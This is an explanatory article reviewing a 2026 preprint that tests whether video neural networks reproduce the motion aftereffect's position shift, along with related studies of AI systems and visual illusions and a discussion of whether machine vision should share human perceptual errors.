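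ConvRNN received 180 frames of stripes, 12 grey frames, 6 frames of the test picture and 50 more grey frames. The preprint gives their durations as about 3 seconds, 0.2 seconds, 0.1 seconds and half a second. The first three are correct at 60 frames per second, but the last assumes 10 milliseconds per frame, which is the network's own time step. At that rate, the stripes lasted only 1.8 seconds and the picture 0.06 seconds. The team read positions from the last of the network's ten layers, averaging its features from 100 to 200 milliseconds after the picture.

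### A small shift in the expected direction

| | Left-right difference | Standard deviation | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.33° | 0.23° | 100% |
| Monkey IT | +0.84° | 0.84° | about 250% |
| SlowFast | +0.019° | 0.024° | about 6% |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° | 0.0050° | about −0.5% |

Yakubovskaya and colleagues tested whether each network's shift was smaller than people's and the monkeys', and in both networks it clearly was. They didn't report whether the shifts differed from zero, but readers can work this out from the published figures. The standard deviations appear to be across the 40 pictures, since that reading roughly reproduces the preprint's own test statistics. For SlowFast, then,

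*t* = 0.019 / (0.024 / √40) ≈ 5.0

Chance variation between pictures would almost never produce a value that large. The shift is in the same direction as people's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.011° to 0.027°, but it is only about a third of a pixel. The same calculation for ConvRNN gives a *t* of about −2.0, which is borderline statistically significant, for a shift of a fortieth of a pixel in the opposite direction.

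SlowFast's shift is therefore consistent across the pictures, but it may not be a faint version of the illusion. The network has no random noise, so the same clip always produces the same features. Any difference between the two stripe videos could shift nearly all the decoded positions the same way. For example, one video might have ended with a bright stripe where the other ended with a dark one. The team could check this by starting the stripes at different points in their cycle and by adding stripes that drift up and down. If the decoded positions always moved against the stripes, SlowFast would have a weak aftereffect.

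### The earlier report of a bias

In a 2024 poster abstract, Yakubovskaya and colleagues reported that SlowFast "demonstrated a similar bias" to the one in monkey IT. They presented the network as a starting point for studying how the dorsal and ventral streams might together produce aftereffects. The preprint uses the same network as evidence that current designs lack the necessary mechanism.

| | 2024 abstract | 2026 preprint |
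|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3 | 2 |
| Directions of the stripes | four | left and right |
| SlowFast layer | not stated | last stage of the slow stream |
| Size of SlowFast's shift | not stated | +0.019° |
| Description of the result | "a similar bias" | "failed to generate position biases" |

The preprint doesn't cite the poster or mention the earlier result when it describes SlowFast. The abstract doesn't give the size of the network's bias, so the two texts don't show whether the measurement changed or only its description. A shift of 0.019° is similar in direction to the monkeys' shift but much smaller.

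For now, the discrepancy with the team's 2024 result is a reason to put less weight on the SlowFast result than its statistics alone would justify. Those statistics measure how the shift varies across pictures, but not how much it depends on the choice of layer, frames and stripes. If different choices led to the different result in 2024, the null result is more fragile than it looks. Publishing both analyses together would show whether they did, without new recordings.

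### What training gave the networks

SlowFast learned from about 240,000 video clips, each labelled with one of 400 human actions. During training, the program mirrored clips at random without changing their labels, so a person running left and the same person running right counted as the same action. Before naming the action, the network averages its features over the whole frame and all the time points. The last stage, which the York team read, therefore needs little information about the direction of motion or exact position.

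A network can still retain information it doesn't need. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.95 for horizontal positions decoded after either adapter, so position survives. Direction might too, and the team could check by fitting a second decoder to the features it already has, to read which way the stripes had drifted from the network's response to the test picture. If that decoder failed, the illusion would be missing simply because the network no longer had any trace of the direction. It would be more interesting if the decoder succeeded, because SlowFast would then be carrying a trace of the motion that barely affects its position signal.

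ConvRNN had even less opportunity to learn about motion. It was trained on still photographs from ImageNet and normally receives the same picture at every time step, so the York team had to modify the code to feed it a changing sequence. Its state starts at zero for each picture, so during training it never had to handle activity left over from an earlier one. Any difference between its responses to leftward and rightward stripes would be accidental, as in the static networks, so its near-zero result is not much more surprising than theirs.

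Yakubovskaya and colleagues partly attribute the networks' results to their training objectives, and these reasons support that explanation. But the lack of a reward for the illusion can't be the whole explanation, because presumably nothing rewarded people or monkeys for misplacing objects either. If the illusion is a by-product of suppressed motion neurons, a network with similar parts could make the same error without being rewarded for it.

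SlowFast probably has units that respond to particular directions of motion, at least in its fast stream. It has no built-in mechanism that weakens a unit after prolonged use. Training could produce a similar effect by giving earlier frames negative weights, but naming actions doesn't obviously require it. In the static networks with simulated fading, units weakened but couldn't detect direction. The team didn't test a network with both direction detection and fading, so its experiments don't show how such a network would respond.

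### Details of the test that could hide a shift

The slow stream processes only 8 frames, and the fast stream processes 32. If the team spread them evenly over the 3.1 seconds of video, the slow frames were about 0.4 seconds apart and the fast frames about 0.1 seconds apart. If it used the spacing from the network's training, with video at 30 frames per second, the gaps were about 0.27 and 0.07 seconds, and the clip covered only about the last two seconds. The preprint's methods don't specify which spacing the team used. With either spacing, at most one slow frame could contain the test picture, because it lasted a tenth of a second.

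Wide gaps between frames can also reverse the apparent direction of the stripes, as they do with wagon wheels in old films. Stripes that move 0.6 of a cycle between frames produce the same frames as stripes that move 0.4 of a cycle the other way. This reversal begins when the stripes drift faster than 5 cycles per second if frames are 0.1 seconds apart, but at only 1.25 cycles per second if they are 0.4 seconds apart. If the fast stream had registered the wrong direction, any aftereffect would have been reversed too. SlowFast's small shift has the correct sign, which is mild evidence against this, and the speed of the stripes would show whether a reversal was possible.

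The methods also don't specify which time point the published shift comes from. The team fitted a separate decoder for each of the slow stream's 8 time points and applied it to the same time point in the videos with stripes. Stripes filled the screen at nearly all of those time points. The high correlation after adaptation suggests that the published shift comes from features that contained the picture, but the preprint should state this.

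Adaptation was also shorter than in the monkeys, which watched one direction for most of a session. SlowFast starts afresh with each clip, so adaptation could not build up over 40 clips with the same stripes. Repetition alone would therefore probably not have produced a larger shift.

It was reasonable for the team to read only the slow stream, because they wanted the part of the network that best corresponds to the ventral stream. The fast stream had already passed its results to the slow stream four times before the layer they read, so this limitation is less serious than it would be if the streams were separate. The team would still have missed a shift confined to the fast stream, but decoding position from that stream too would take little effort.

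A bigger concern is how the team prepared the features for decoding. It rescaled them across the pictures, which normally means setting each unit's lowest response to 0 and its highest to 1. The methods list no such step for the monkey recordings. Suppose a unit responds to three pictures at 10, 12 and 14, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. An adapter then lowers every response by two, to 8, 10 and 12. If the team rescaled these separately, they would also become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the loss would disappear. In the earlier three-unit example, the same kind of loss moved the decoded position by half a degree.

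The preprint doesn't specify whether the team rescaled each condition separately or used the unadapted range for all of them, which would avoid the problem. To test whether the analysis can detect a shift at all, the team could move all 40 pictures five pixels to the left, process them as if they had followed an adapter, and check whether the decoded positions move by about 0.3°. The preprint doesn't describe a control like this, so it's hard to be sure how much of the null result comes from the networks and how much from the analysis.

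### The proposed remedies

Yakubovskaya and colleagues suspect that these networks lack an interaction between motion and form, combined with responses whose strength depends on recent history. They suggest adding parts modelled on MT that feed into IT-like layers. SlowFast already has a basic version of this connection, so joining a motion stream to a form stream isn't enough. The motion signal would have to alter position in a particular way, and the network would need a mechanism that weakens responses based on recent history.

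For the weakening, they propose suppression that differs between units according to what those units respond to. One candidate is divisive normalization, which divides a unit's response by the combined activity of a group of units:

response = input / (constant + activity of the group)

If the group's activity includes its recent past, a unit whose neighbors responded strongly to the stripes would respond less to the next picture. A natural first experiment would be to add the suppression rule from Vinken and colleagues to SlowFast's fast stream. That would combine direction detection with use-dependent weakening without having to change the existing weights.

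The team also wants recurrence and feedback that keep perception consistent. ConvRNN already has both kinds of connection, so this is largely a proposal about training. In the preprint, the team suggests replacing category naming with "perceptually aligned tasks, such as position estimation under adaptation". It is hard to decide what should count as the right answer in such a task. If training rewards the network for matching people's clicks, it will learn the illusion because the experimenters taught it, and the result will do little to explain why the illusion exists. The network will learn to correct for the stripes if it is rewarded for pixel position instead.

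It might be better to train a network on a task that doesn't involve the illusion, such as tracking blurred objects as they move. In the tracking model of Kwon and colleagues, an observer doing this task has a reason to let velocity influence its estimate of position. If the network also had units that weaken with use, it might misplace still objects after an adapter without being trained to. That would be much stronger evidence about the cause of the illusion than a network fitted to reproduce it.

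The last proposal is to fit networks directly to the way IT neurons adapt. This risks repeating the weakness of the IT-derived transformation, in which the team put the monkeys' shift into the networks and then measured it there. The team could avoid this by fitting the networks only to activity recorded during the stripes, then checking whether they predict the shifted positions of the pictures afterwards.

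### Does "state-of-the-art" fit?

The York team calls its video networks "state-of-the-art" in the preprint's abstract, and Neuroscience News refers to "current state-of-the-art AI vision networks". The description fit SlowFast in December 2018. The best version that Feichtenhofer and colleagues tested correctly named 79.8% of the actions in Kinetics-400, a standard video collection, 2.1 percentage points above the previous record. The York team's version has 50 layers and 8 slow frames, which matches a smaller one that scored 77.0%. The design was more than seven years old when the preprint appeared.

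ConvRNN fits the description less well. The preprint groups it with "action recognition networks" and at one point describes both networks as trained on video, but its list of models gives ConvRNN's task as recognising objects in ImageNet photographs. Setting records was not ConvRNN's main purpose either. Nayebi and colleagues, who included Kohitij Kar, wanted a model of the visual system, and their 2018 forerunner matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, an ordinary static network, with about three-quarters as many adjustable numbers.

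The preprint's title makes a claim about "current artificial vision networks", but only two of the nine networks could have contradicted it, and only one of those two had been trained on moving images. Older networks are still a sensible place to start for learning which mechanisms produce the illusion, because researchers know their designs well. The preprint calls SlowFast a choice for "an initial test".

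Kar's later work also suggests that other networks were more promising candidates than SlowFast. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, compared several kinds of network with macaque IT. Most video-recognition networks did poorly when objects changed in appearance but kept the same motion, while people and monkey IT performed well. Networks that learn by predicting what comes next matched IT most closely, but the York study of the aftereffect didn't include any of them.

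## Do other AI systems fall for motion illusions?

Some AI systems fall for some motion illusions. Networks trained to predict the next frame of a video have produced false rotation, false colours and misplaced objects when shown displays that fool people in similar ways. Most networks built to measure motion or name actions have not made these errors. The human-like responses are also inconsistent, since a network can respond like a person to a coloured picture but not to the same picture in grey.

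### A still picture that seems to turn

Rotating Snakes is a still picture made of discs, each with several concentric rings. A sequence of light and dark steps repeats around every ring, and most people see the rings turn, especially just after a blink or a small eye movement. The order of the steps determines which way the rings seem to turn. Unlike the motion aftereffect, this illusion doesn't require people to watch a moving pattern first.

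Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, reported that PredNet predicted rotation in this picture. PredNet is a video network whose layers keep predicting their own next input and pass on the errors. But Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, found that retrained copies of PredNet reproduced the illusion inconsistently, and that none reproduced it in a greyscale version, which people do see turning. One trained copy of a network is therefore a small sample, a bit like testing one person. The York study also used one copy of each network.

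Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, using ten networks that measure motion. Most of these compute optical flow, a map of arrows showing how far and in which direction each part of the image has moved. Engineers designed six of the networks for accuracy, and the other four have features based on the brain's motion pathway.

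The test pictures had six rings of 24 repeating elements, in greyscale, blue–yellow or red–green. People usually see all three versions turn counterclockwise. Control pictures had the same colours in a different order, which removes the illusion. Because the networks have no eyes, the team imitated eye movements by making the whole picture jump 15 to 120 pixels. They also tried a still picture and one that appeared suddenly.

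To score each network, the team compared its arrows with those of a disc turning counterclockwise:

score = sum of (network's arrow · rotation's arrow) / (*N* × *R*)

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two arrows point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. *N* and *R* are the overall sizes of the two sets of arrows. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means rotation in the opposite direction.

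A jump of the whole picture adds the same arrow everywhere. This makes *N* larger but adds nothing to the top line, because opposite sides of a turning disc move in opposite directions. If a network registered perfect rotation plus a jump twice as strong, it would score 1/√(1 + 2²), or about 0.45. A low score could therefore come from a weak illusion combined with a strong jump. This is unlikely for the engineering networks the team compared most closely, because they produced nearly identical arrows for the illusion and control pictures.

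Nine of the ten networks measured real rotation reasonably well. With the unchanging picture, the engineering networks detected little or no motion, which is correct because all the frames are the same. When the picture jumped, they mostly detected the jump. Three of the four brain-inspired networks gave almost no motion, scattered motion or mainly vertical motion.

Dual, a network designed to imitate human motion vision, was the exception. With small jumps, it produced patches of counterclockwise flow for the greyscale and blue–yellow pictures and scored close to zero on their controls. The flow reversed when the team reversed the order of the steps, so Dual is not simply biased toward counterclockwise motion. But its rotation was never smooth across the whole disc, and the location of the patches changed with the direction of the jump.

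### Why one network responded

Dual has two channels. One uses filters that respond to moving changes in brightness, much as some V1 neurons do. The other learns to detect subtler motion from the colour frames, including motion that can't be detected from brightness changes alone. The network then merges the channels and refines the result over six rounds, during which distant parts of the image can influence one another. Its designers compare this stage to MT.

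Rosario and colleagues read the flow at several points along this route. The brightness channel alone gave almost no illusory rotation, even after all six rounds. Adding the second channel produced some, and the later rounds strengthened it. When the team retrained Dual without one channel or the other, its match with people dropped substantially in both cases. Both versions still measured real rotation accurately, so they hadn't lost the general ability to detect motion.

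Dual's response to the illusion also depended on its training videos, which included objects without texture and objects with shiny or other non-matte surfaces, whose highlights and reflections can move differently from the object. Removing both kinds of object from the training largely eliminated the illusion. Yet two other networks trained on the same videos as Dual responded much more weakly than Dual did. One of them, ME-Attention, differs from Dual mainly in lacking the second channel.

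These experiments come closer to identifying a cause than the York comparison does, because Rosario and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a network that responded to the illusion. The York networks differed in design, training and age, so a difference in how two of them responded would have been hard to explain. Rosario and colleagues suggest that explanations of Rotating Snakes based only on brightness detectors may be incomplete, but this conclusion would be stronger if Dual responded more reliably.

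The team's own further test shows how unreliable it is. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each colour version, each with up to three jumps of random size, direction and timing. The flow in some versions changed direction:

| Version | People see | Dual, with jumps chosen by the team | Dual, with random jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | counterclockwise | counterclockwise | slightly more often clockwise, no different from the control |
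| Blue–yellow | counterclockwise | counterclockwise | counterclockwise |
| Red–green | counterclockwise | often clockwise | counterclockwise |

Only the blue–yellow result held up in both tests. The analysis of Dual's successive stages used the greyscale picture with a fixed 30-pixel jump, so part of the evidence about the mechanism comes from the version that failed with random jumps. Repeating that analysis with the blue–yellow picture and random jumps would test the explanation.

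Dual's success doesn't carry over well to related illusions either. In the central drift illusion, where wedges seem to creep slowly round, none of the networks tested produced the rotation. Dual did better on the Ouchi illusion, in which the middle of a pattern seems to slide against its surroundings. Both Dual and ME-Attention gave the centre and surround different speeds. Since ME-Attention has no second channel, brightness detectors may be enough to produce that illusion.

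### Misplaced moving objects

In the double-drift illusion, a patch with drifting stripes seems to follow a tilted path. This illusion is closer to the York experiment because it changes where an object appears to be. In *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, Maechler and Soni (2025) asked whether video networks represent the patch's real path or the tilted one.

They compared network activity, people's judgments and fMRI scans for the same set of displays. For each layer of a network, they made a table of how much its activity differed between every pair of displays. Suppose display A is the illusion, B is a patch that really follows the tilted path A appears to take, and C is a patch that follows A's real path without drifting stripes. The layer's activity for A should resemble its activity for B if the layer represents what people see, or its activity for C if it represents the physical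 path.

In every network they tested, the layers matched the physical path better than the illusory one. They describe one network in detail, a video transformer that learned to name actions from Kinetics-400, the collection used to train SlowFast. Its tables also resembled those from human brain areas V1, V2, V3, V4 and MT, but not MST, a later motion area. This is consistent with its match to the physical path, because early visual areas also seem to represent mainly that path. The network resembles those stages of human vision but does not reproduce the illusion that people eventually see.

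Maechler and Soni also blurred each frame as if the viewer were looking at a point 8° away, because the illusion depends on poor position information at the edge of vision. This didn't change the result. A network that only has to name an action has no obvious need to track a patch the way Kwon and colleagues' model does, so blurring its input may only make the patch harder to locate.

However, comparing whole tables could miss a small effect. SlowFast's shift in the York study was consistent across pictures but only a third of a pixel, which would hardly alter a table dominated by much larger differences between displays. It would be more sensitive to fit a decoder to patches that really follow tilted paths and then apply it to the illusion. Liu and colleagues did something similar with brain scans.

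Other networks do misplace moving objects. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) report in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* that PredNet shows a counterpart of the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object appears ahead of a still one flashed beside it. They trained PredNet on videos from a car-mounted camera, without any examples of the illusion.

This is fairly easy to explain in a predictive network. Its output is supposed to show the next frame, so it should place a moving object further along its path, but it can't anticipate an unexpected flash in the same way. That makes the result less surprising, but it still shows that motion can affect where a network places an object without anyone training it to produce an illusion. PredNet wouldn't necessarily misplace a still object after the motion had stopped, because that would require the earlier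 motion to leave some lasting change in the network's activity.

### Colours from a black-and-white top

Benham's top is a disc with a black-and-white pattern that seems to show faint colours when it spins. The illusion depends on motion but is one of colour, so it provides only indirect evidence about the motion aftereffect. Kyohei Ueda, Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe (who had also worked on the 2018 Rotating Snakes study) showed the top to a network trained to predict the next image in natural videos. According to the National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026), faint colours appeared in the predicted images even though the input contained none.

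People see different colours in arcs at different distances from the centre, and the colours can reverse when the top spins the other way. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) reports that the network's colours changed like people's when the researchers moved the arcs or reversed the spin. This similarity suggests that the colours may not be just an ordinary mistake of the kind a network can make when its input looks nothing like its training videos.

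The researchers controlled the network's training videos, so they could also investigate what caused the illusory colours. They tried natural videos, computer graphics and simple scenes of moving red, green and blue squares. When they changed the colours of the moving objects in the training videos, the illusory colours changed too. Learning which colours tend to go with which movements appears to be one way to produce colours from a black-and-white display.

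The institute's announcement also suggests that people's illusory colours may not arise entirely in the retina. The experiment makes this more plausible but can't establish it, because a network can reach the same result as a person in a different way. If people's colours come from learned links between colour and motion, watching, for example, red things move one way and green things the other for a long time should change the colours they see in the top. If their colours never changed, the network would be a poor guide to the human illusion.

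### Adaptation without a fatigue rule

Of all this work, an experiment on tilted patterns comes closest to testing a predictive network on an aftereffect. In *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025) had five people look at patterns with one orientation for a minute, and for five more seconds before each trial. In each trial, they judged which of two new patterns was turned further clockwise. After adaptation, they were better at telling apart orientations close to the one they had adapted to, slightly better at right angles to it, and somewhat worse in between.

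PredNet showed the same change when the researchers tested it in a simulated version of the experiment. It had only learned to predict the next frame of natural videos. It had no added rule that weakens units after use, such as the one Vinken and colleagues gave AlexNet.

Mao and colleagues suggest why this training could be enough. They analysed what reached people's retinas as they moved around outdoors, and found that the orientations people had just seen were also the most likely to come next. A predictive system therefore benefits from representing recent orientations more precisely. Their study also supports the usefulness of adaptation better than anything in the York data, because people became more accurate at a task. They also became less accurate at some orientations, so adaptation seems to redistribute precision without increasing the total.

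The experiment measured how finely PredNet distinguished orientations, but an illusion also requires a *bias*. PredNet could represent recent orientations more precisely without misreporting any. Orientation is also visible in a single frame, unlike the direction of drifting stripes. Still, the result suggests that training a network to predict can produce adaptation as a by-product.

### Newer video networks and IT cortex

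Kar's laboratory has compared several kinds of video network with monkey IT on tests other than the aftereffect. In *Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026), two monkeys watched 300-millisecond natural videos while the team recorded from 131 sites. Static networks predicted early IT responses fairly well but were much worse at predicting responses about half a second after the video began. Video networks did modestly better at that later stage. Recurrent networks did no better than static ones, which fits ConvRNN's poor performance on the aftereffect.

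The team then replaced everything in the videos with random dots that moved as the original objects had, so that only the motion remained and no single frame showed an object. A decoder trained to read the direction of motion from IT activity during the natural videos still worked on the dot videos. The same kind of decoder fell to chance when it used features from the video networks.

This may help explain the York result. The York study used moving stripes as the adapter and a picture of something quite different, such as a bear, as the test. People still see the position shift when the adapter and test look very different, as McGraw and colleagues found. If a network's motion signals depend on what the moving thing looks like, the stripes may have little effect on the features that later represent the bear. The test doesn't rule out that the networks held motion information in a different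 form, which a new decoder fitted to the random dots might have found.

Video networks did better with camouflaged animals. Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar, in *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, asked people and networks to estimate the position and size of animals that were hard to pick out from their backgrounds. When the animals kept still, image and video networks were about equally accurate. When the animals moved, people and several video networks became more accurate, but image networks didn't. The networks that matched IT more closely also behaved more like people.

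So motion can influence how some video networks locate objects, and here it makes them more accurate. But they may be doing something much simpler than the tracking that Kwon and colleagues propose. When a camouflaged animal moves, its outline stands out from the background, and a network that combines frames can use that outline without letting the animal's speed affect its estimated position. The direction of the errors could help distinguish these explanations. If speed influences the estimates, they should tend to fall ahead of the animal, or at least shift with its direction, whereas if the network only finds the outline more easily, the errors should shrink without shifting to one side.

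Video networks also depend on what came before. Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar (2026), in *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History*, used IT activity to estimate how long an object had stayed in view. They compared natural videos with versions that had the same frames in scrambled order:

| | Accuracy gained when frames were in natural order (difference in correlation) |
|---|---|
| Monkey IT | about 0.08 |
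| Video networks | about 0.07 |
| Static networks | about 0.01 (consistent with zero) |

The gain in the video networks was statistically indistinguishable from the gain in IT, although the networks' estimates were less accurate overall. A complete lack of memory therefore can't explain why a video network fails to show the aftereffect. But scrambled videos are unlike anything in normal training, which could reduce accuracy even if nothing in the network adapts. A network can depend on the order of frames without responding less after prolonged use, and the aftereffect probably requires that reduced response.

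Networks that learn by predicting seem the most promising to try next. They came closest to matching IT in Kar's later comparison of dynamic vision. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* (Bai, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage when people and monkeys had to work out an object's shape from its motion. Predictive video models best matched both the monkeys' neural responses and people's behaviour.

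However, nobody appears to have tested a predictive network on the position shift that follows motion. SlowFast and ConvRNN seem to be the only temporal networks with published results for it, and both were trained on classification. The York team's stripes, pictures and decoder would need few changes to work with PredNet or a newer predictive model. Researchers would need to train several copies of the network, because PredNet's response to Rotating Snakes varied so much between copies. They would also need to fit the decoder to the network's internal features as well as its predicted images, because a predicted frame might be slightly displaced for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

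### Chatbots and famous illusions

Chatbots that accept pictures pose a different problem, because their training text includes descriptions of illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A chatbot that answers "equal" may have compared the circles, or recognised the picture and repeated the textbook answer.

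Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these possibilities by altering 27 classic illusions so that the textbook answer became wrong. The two circles, for example, might now really differ in size. They also made control pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. To score a point, a model had to answer both a question and its opposite correctly ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"), so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5's results were:

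| | Original picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 91.7% | 4.5% |
| Control | 96.6% | 52.2% |

A score of 4.5% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-5 must have kept giving the familiar answer when the picture contradicted it. It also missed about half of the changes in the control pictures, where there was no illusion to recognise, so recall isn't the only problem. Other models failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy depended on the size of the change, while some of the Qwen models seemed to have more basic trouble comparing what was in the picture.

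Recall helps models less with photographs of real scenes. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs that mislead people at first glance and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these scores may be out of date. The scores also don't measure how often the models share people's illusions, because a wrong answer could match a person's first impression or be a different mistake.

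Chatbots can also report illusions that aren't there. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Tomer Ullman (2024) using pictures that resemble well-known illusions but don't contain them, and conclude from this and similar research that such errors come mainly from prior knowledge. An older example, from Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?*, seems at first to contradict this. In a photograph with a blue filter, sashimi looks pink to people even though its pixels are not. GPT-4V also called it pink, and it couldn't have memorised the answer because the photograph had never been online. But it might have answered "pink" just because it recognised the food, since sashimi is often pink.

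None of these chatbot tests used moving stripes, so they provide no evidence about the motion aftereffect. The aftereffect would be a better test than a famous illusion in one respect, because textbooks don't give the apparent position of a bear in a particular picture. A chatbot might still recognise that the stripes are meant to cause an aftereffect and shift its answer to match how people are known to respond. To guard against this, researchers could ask for positions in many pictures and include stripes that flicker without drifting. They could also check whether the model's internal features shift along with its answers.

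## Should machine vision make the same mistakes as people?

Whether a machine should share people's errors depends on what the machine is for. A network meant to explain primate vision should reproduce the motion aftereffect, because primate vision produces it. A machine that steers or grasps needs an object's true position. A machine that predicts what a person will see has to account for the person's error, but it doesn't have to make the same one.

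Yakubovskaya and colleagues write that the networks "fail" to show position shifts "despite accurately encoding object position". "Fail" can only mean failing to match primates, since people misplaced the object. In an ordinary test of accuracy, the absence of these shifts would be an advantage.

Although the stripes didn't shift the positions decoded from the transformer, ViT-L32, those positions were often inaccurate. They correlated with pixel positions at only 0.59 horizontally and 0.70 vertically. For pictures spread out like the 40 test pictures, that means a typical horizontal error of about 1°, three times the left-right difference in people.

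### Claims about safety

Neuroscience News writes that the research "establishes" that building AI that works "safely and intuitively alongside humans" takes training on "dynamic perceptual computations", but the study didn't test this. The York team measured where people clicked, how IT neurons responded while monkeys kept their eyes still, and which positions a decoder read from the networks. It didn't measure safety, have anyone work alongside a machine, or train a network on such computations, so it couldn't compare that training with ordinary training.

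The claim could still be true. To test it, researchers would need to have people do a task with machines, such as passing objects to each other, and compare machines that are subject to the illusion with machines that aren't.

The researchers' statements in the same article are more modest. Senior author Kohitij Kar says today's AI vision systems "still do not always see the world the way we do", and the results support this for the seven networks whose shifts the preprint reports. He also hopes the work will lead to "better, more brain-like artificial systems", which assumes that more brain-like systems are also better.

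The preprint makes a similar assumption when it says that understanding IT's role provides a "blueprint" for machines with "human-like perceptual robustness". Its experiments didn't measure robustness. The team used the IT-derived transformation to produce the shift in networks, but the preprint reports only the apparent positions of objects, not whether the transformed networks coped any better with blur, noise or moving scenes.

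### Reasons to want the error

The case for shared illusions is strongest in brain science. When two students give the same unusual wrong answers in an exam, that is much stronger evidence that they used the same method than matching right answers would be. Likewise, many kinds of system can locate a bear in a photograph, but few would misplace it by a third of a degree depending on which way some stripes had drifted.

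However, matching a single error is easy. A short program could take the true position, subtract 0.20° after rightward stripes and add 0.13° after leftward ones. It would reproduce people's average shifts exactly without explaining them. A match is better evidence when nobody fitted the model to the illusion, or when the model also predicts something new, such as how quickly the shift fades.

Some researchers think human-like errors could also be useful in engineering. Rosario and colleagues, who tested networks on Rotating Snakes, suggest that models with human perceptual biases may generalise better in real-world settings. They give this as a reason for studying illusions, not as a result of their tests.

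*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of earlier work, gives examples of illusions that help people. Mach bands exaggerate the contrast where light and dark areas meet, which can help radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues. Converging road markings make drivers feel that they are going faster than they are, so they slow down. Yang and colleagues suggest that machines doing similar jobs might benefit from illusion-like mechanisms.

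A simple rule shows what such a mechanism could do:

new brightness = brightness + ½ × (brightness − average of its two neighbours)

A row of pixels at 10, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 12 becomes 10, 10, 9.75, 11, 12.25, 12, 12. One side of the boundary now has a slightly darker band and the other a brighter one, which increases the difference across the boundary from 2 to 2.5. The rule adds no information, but it could make a faint boundary easier for later stages to detect.

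A network can use a rule like this in an early layer and still output the correct brightness, so it can benefit from the rule without making the mistake. The road markings help only because drivers misjudge their speed. A car with a speedometer gains nothing from the same misjudgment, although it might help the car to predict that the driver ahead is about to slow down.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues want machine vision to keep the human biases that help people and avoid those that undermine trust and safety. They note that illusions can distort a witness's memory of distance, lighting or motion, and that advertisers can exploit them. They don't classify the motion aftereffect as helpful or harmful, and it is still unclear whether the position shift helps people.

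### A pedestrian at a level crossing

Suppose a driver waits at a level crossing while a long freight train passes from left to right. The driver keeps looking at a signal on the far side, so the motion sweeps across the retina much as the York stripes did. When the train has gone, a pedestrian is standing still 20 metres ahead, 2° to the right of the car's centreline. If the driver's errors match the York averages, which is a generous assumption outside the laboratory, the positions are:

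| | Angle | Distance right of the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's true position | 2.00° | 70 cm |
| Where the driver sees them after this train | 1.80° | 63 cm |
| Where the driver would see them after a leftward train | 2.13° | 74 cm |

To steer or brake, a driver-assistance system needs the first row. If it used the third, it would leave about 4 centimetres too little room when passing on the pedestrian's left. The system might also want to know where the driver thinks the pedestrian is, perhaps to predict how the driver will steer. It can work that out separately:

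driver's perceived position = measured position + expected shift

For the rightward train, this gives 2.00° − 0.20° = 1.80°. The system has predicted the illusion, and its own measurement is still correct.

Building the illusion into the camera's measurement would work less well even for predicting the driver, because the driver may not have been looking at what the camera recorded. If the driver spent the wait looking at a phone, only the camera would adapt to the train. The pedestrian might have been watching something else, and one displaced measurement can't match both people. With the formula, the system could use a different shift for each of them.

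The difficulty is knowing what shift to expect. The York data give an average for one kind of adapter, shown for a set time to people who kept their eyes on a cross. Real traffic is far more varied, and nobody can measure every case. A network that produced the illusion for the same reasons as the brain might predict the shift in untested situations. This is a good engineering reason to build one, but the network should run alongside the system that locates the pedestrian, not replace it.

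Researchers could instead train a network directly on people's answers. Yang and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which Kubota and colleagues did this for brightness illusions. The networks came close to people's judgments, but some exaggerated the illusion, so this training doesn't guarantee that a network will predict the illusion's strength correctly.

Another reason to keep human errors out of the measurement is that a second observer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a driver and a vision system each overlook one hazard in 100, and their mistakes are independent, only one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. If they always overlook the same hazards, one in 100 gets past both, and the system catches nothing the driver misses.

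Yang and colleagues, however, want machines to fail in ways people can predict. Their concern is real, because machines make errors that no person would. They cite a case in which changes too small for people to see led a captioning model to describe two bears as "two sheep in a field". But giving that model a motion aftereffect wouldn't prevent such errors. Most people couldn't easily predict the aftereffect either, since a driver who sees the pedestrian 7 centimetres out of place doesn't know anything is wrong.

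Seven centimetres is also much less than the width of a person, and the illusion fades within seconds. The illusion would rarely change what a driver does, so it is a weak reason to redesign a safety system. Studying larger errors in judging distance or speed would better test whether modelling the driver's perception prevents accidents.

### Does better AI still mean a better brain model?

For some years, networks seemed to become more like the brain as they became more accurate. If that had continued, engineers wouldn't have to choose between the two. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the match to primate vision has since levelled off, and in some cases worsened.

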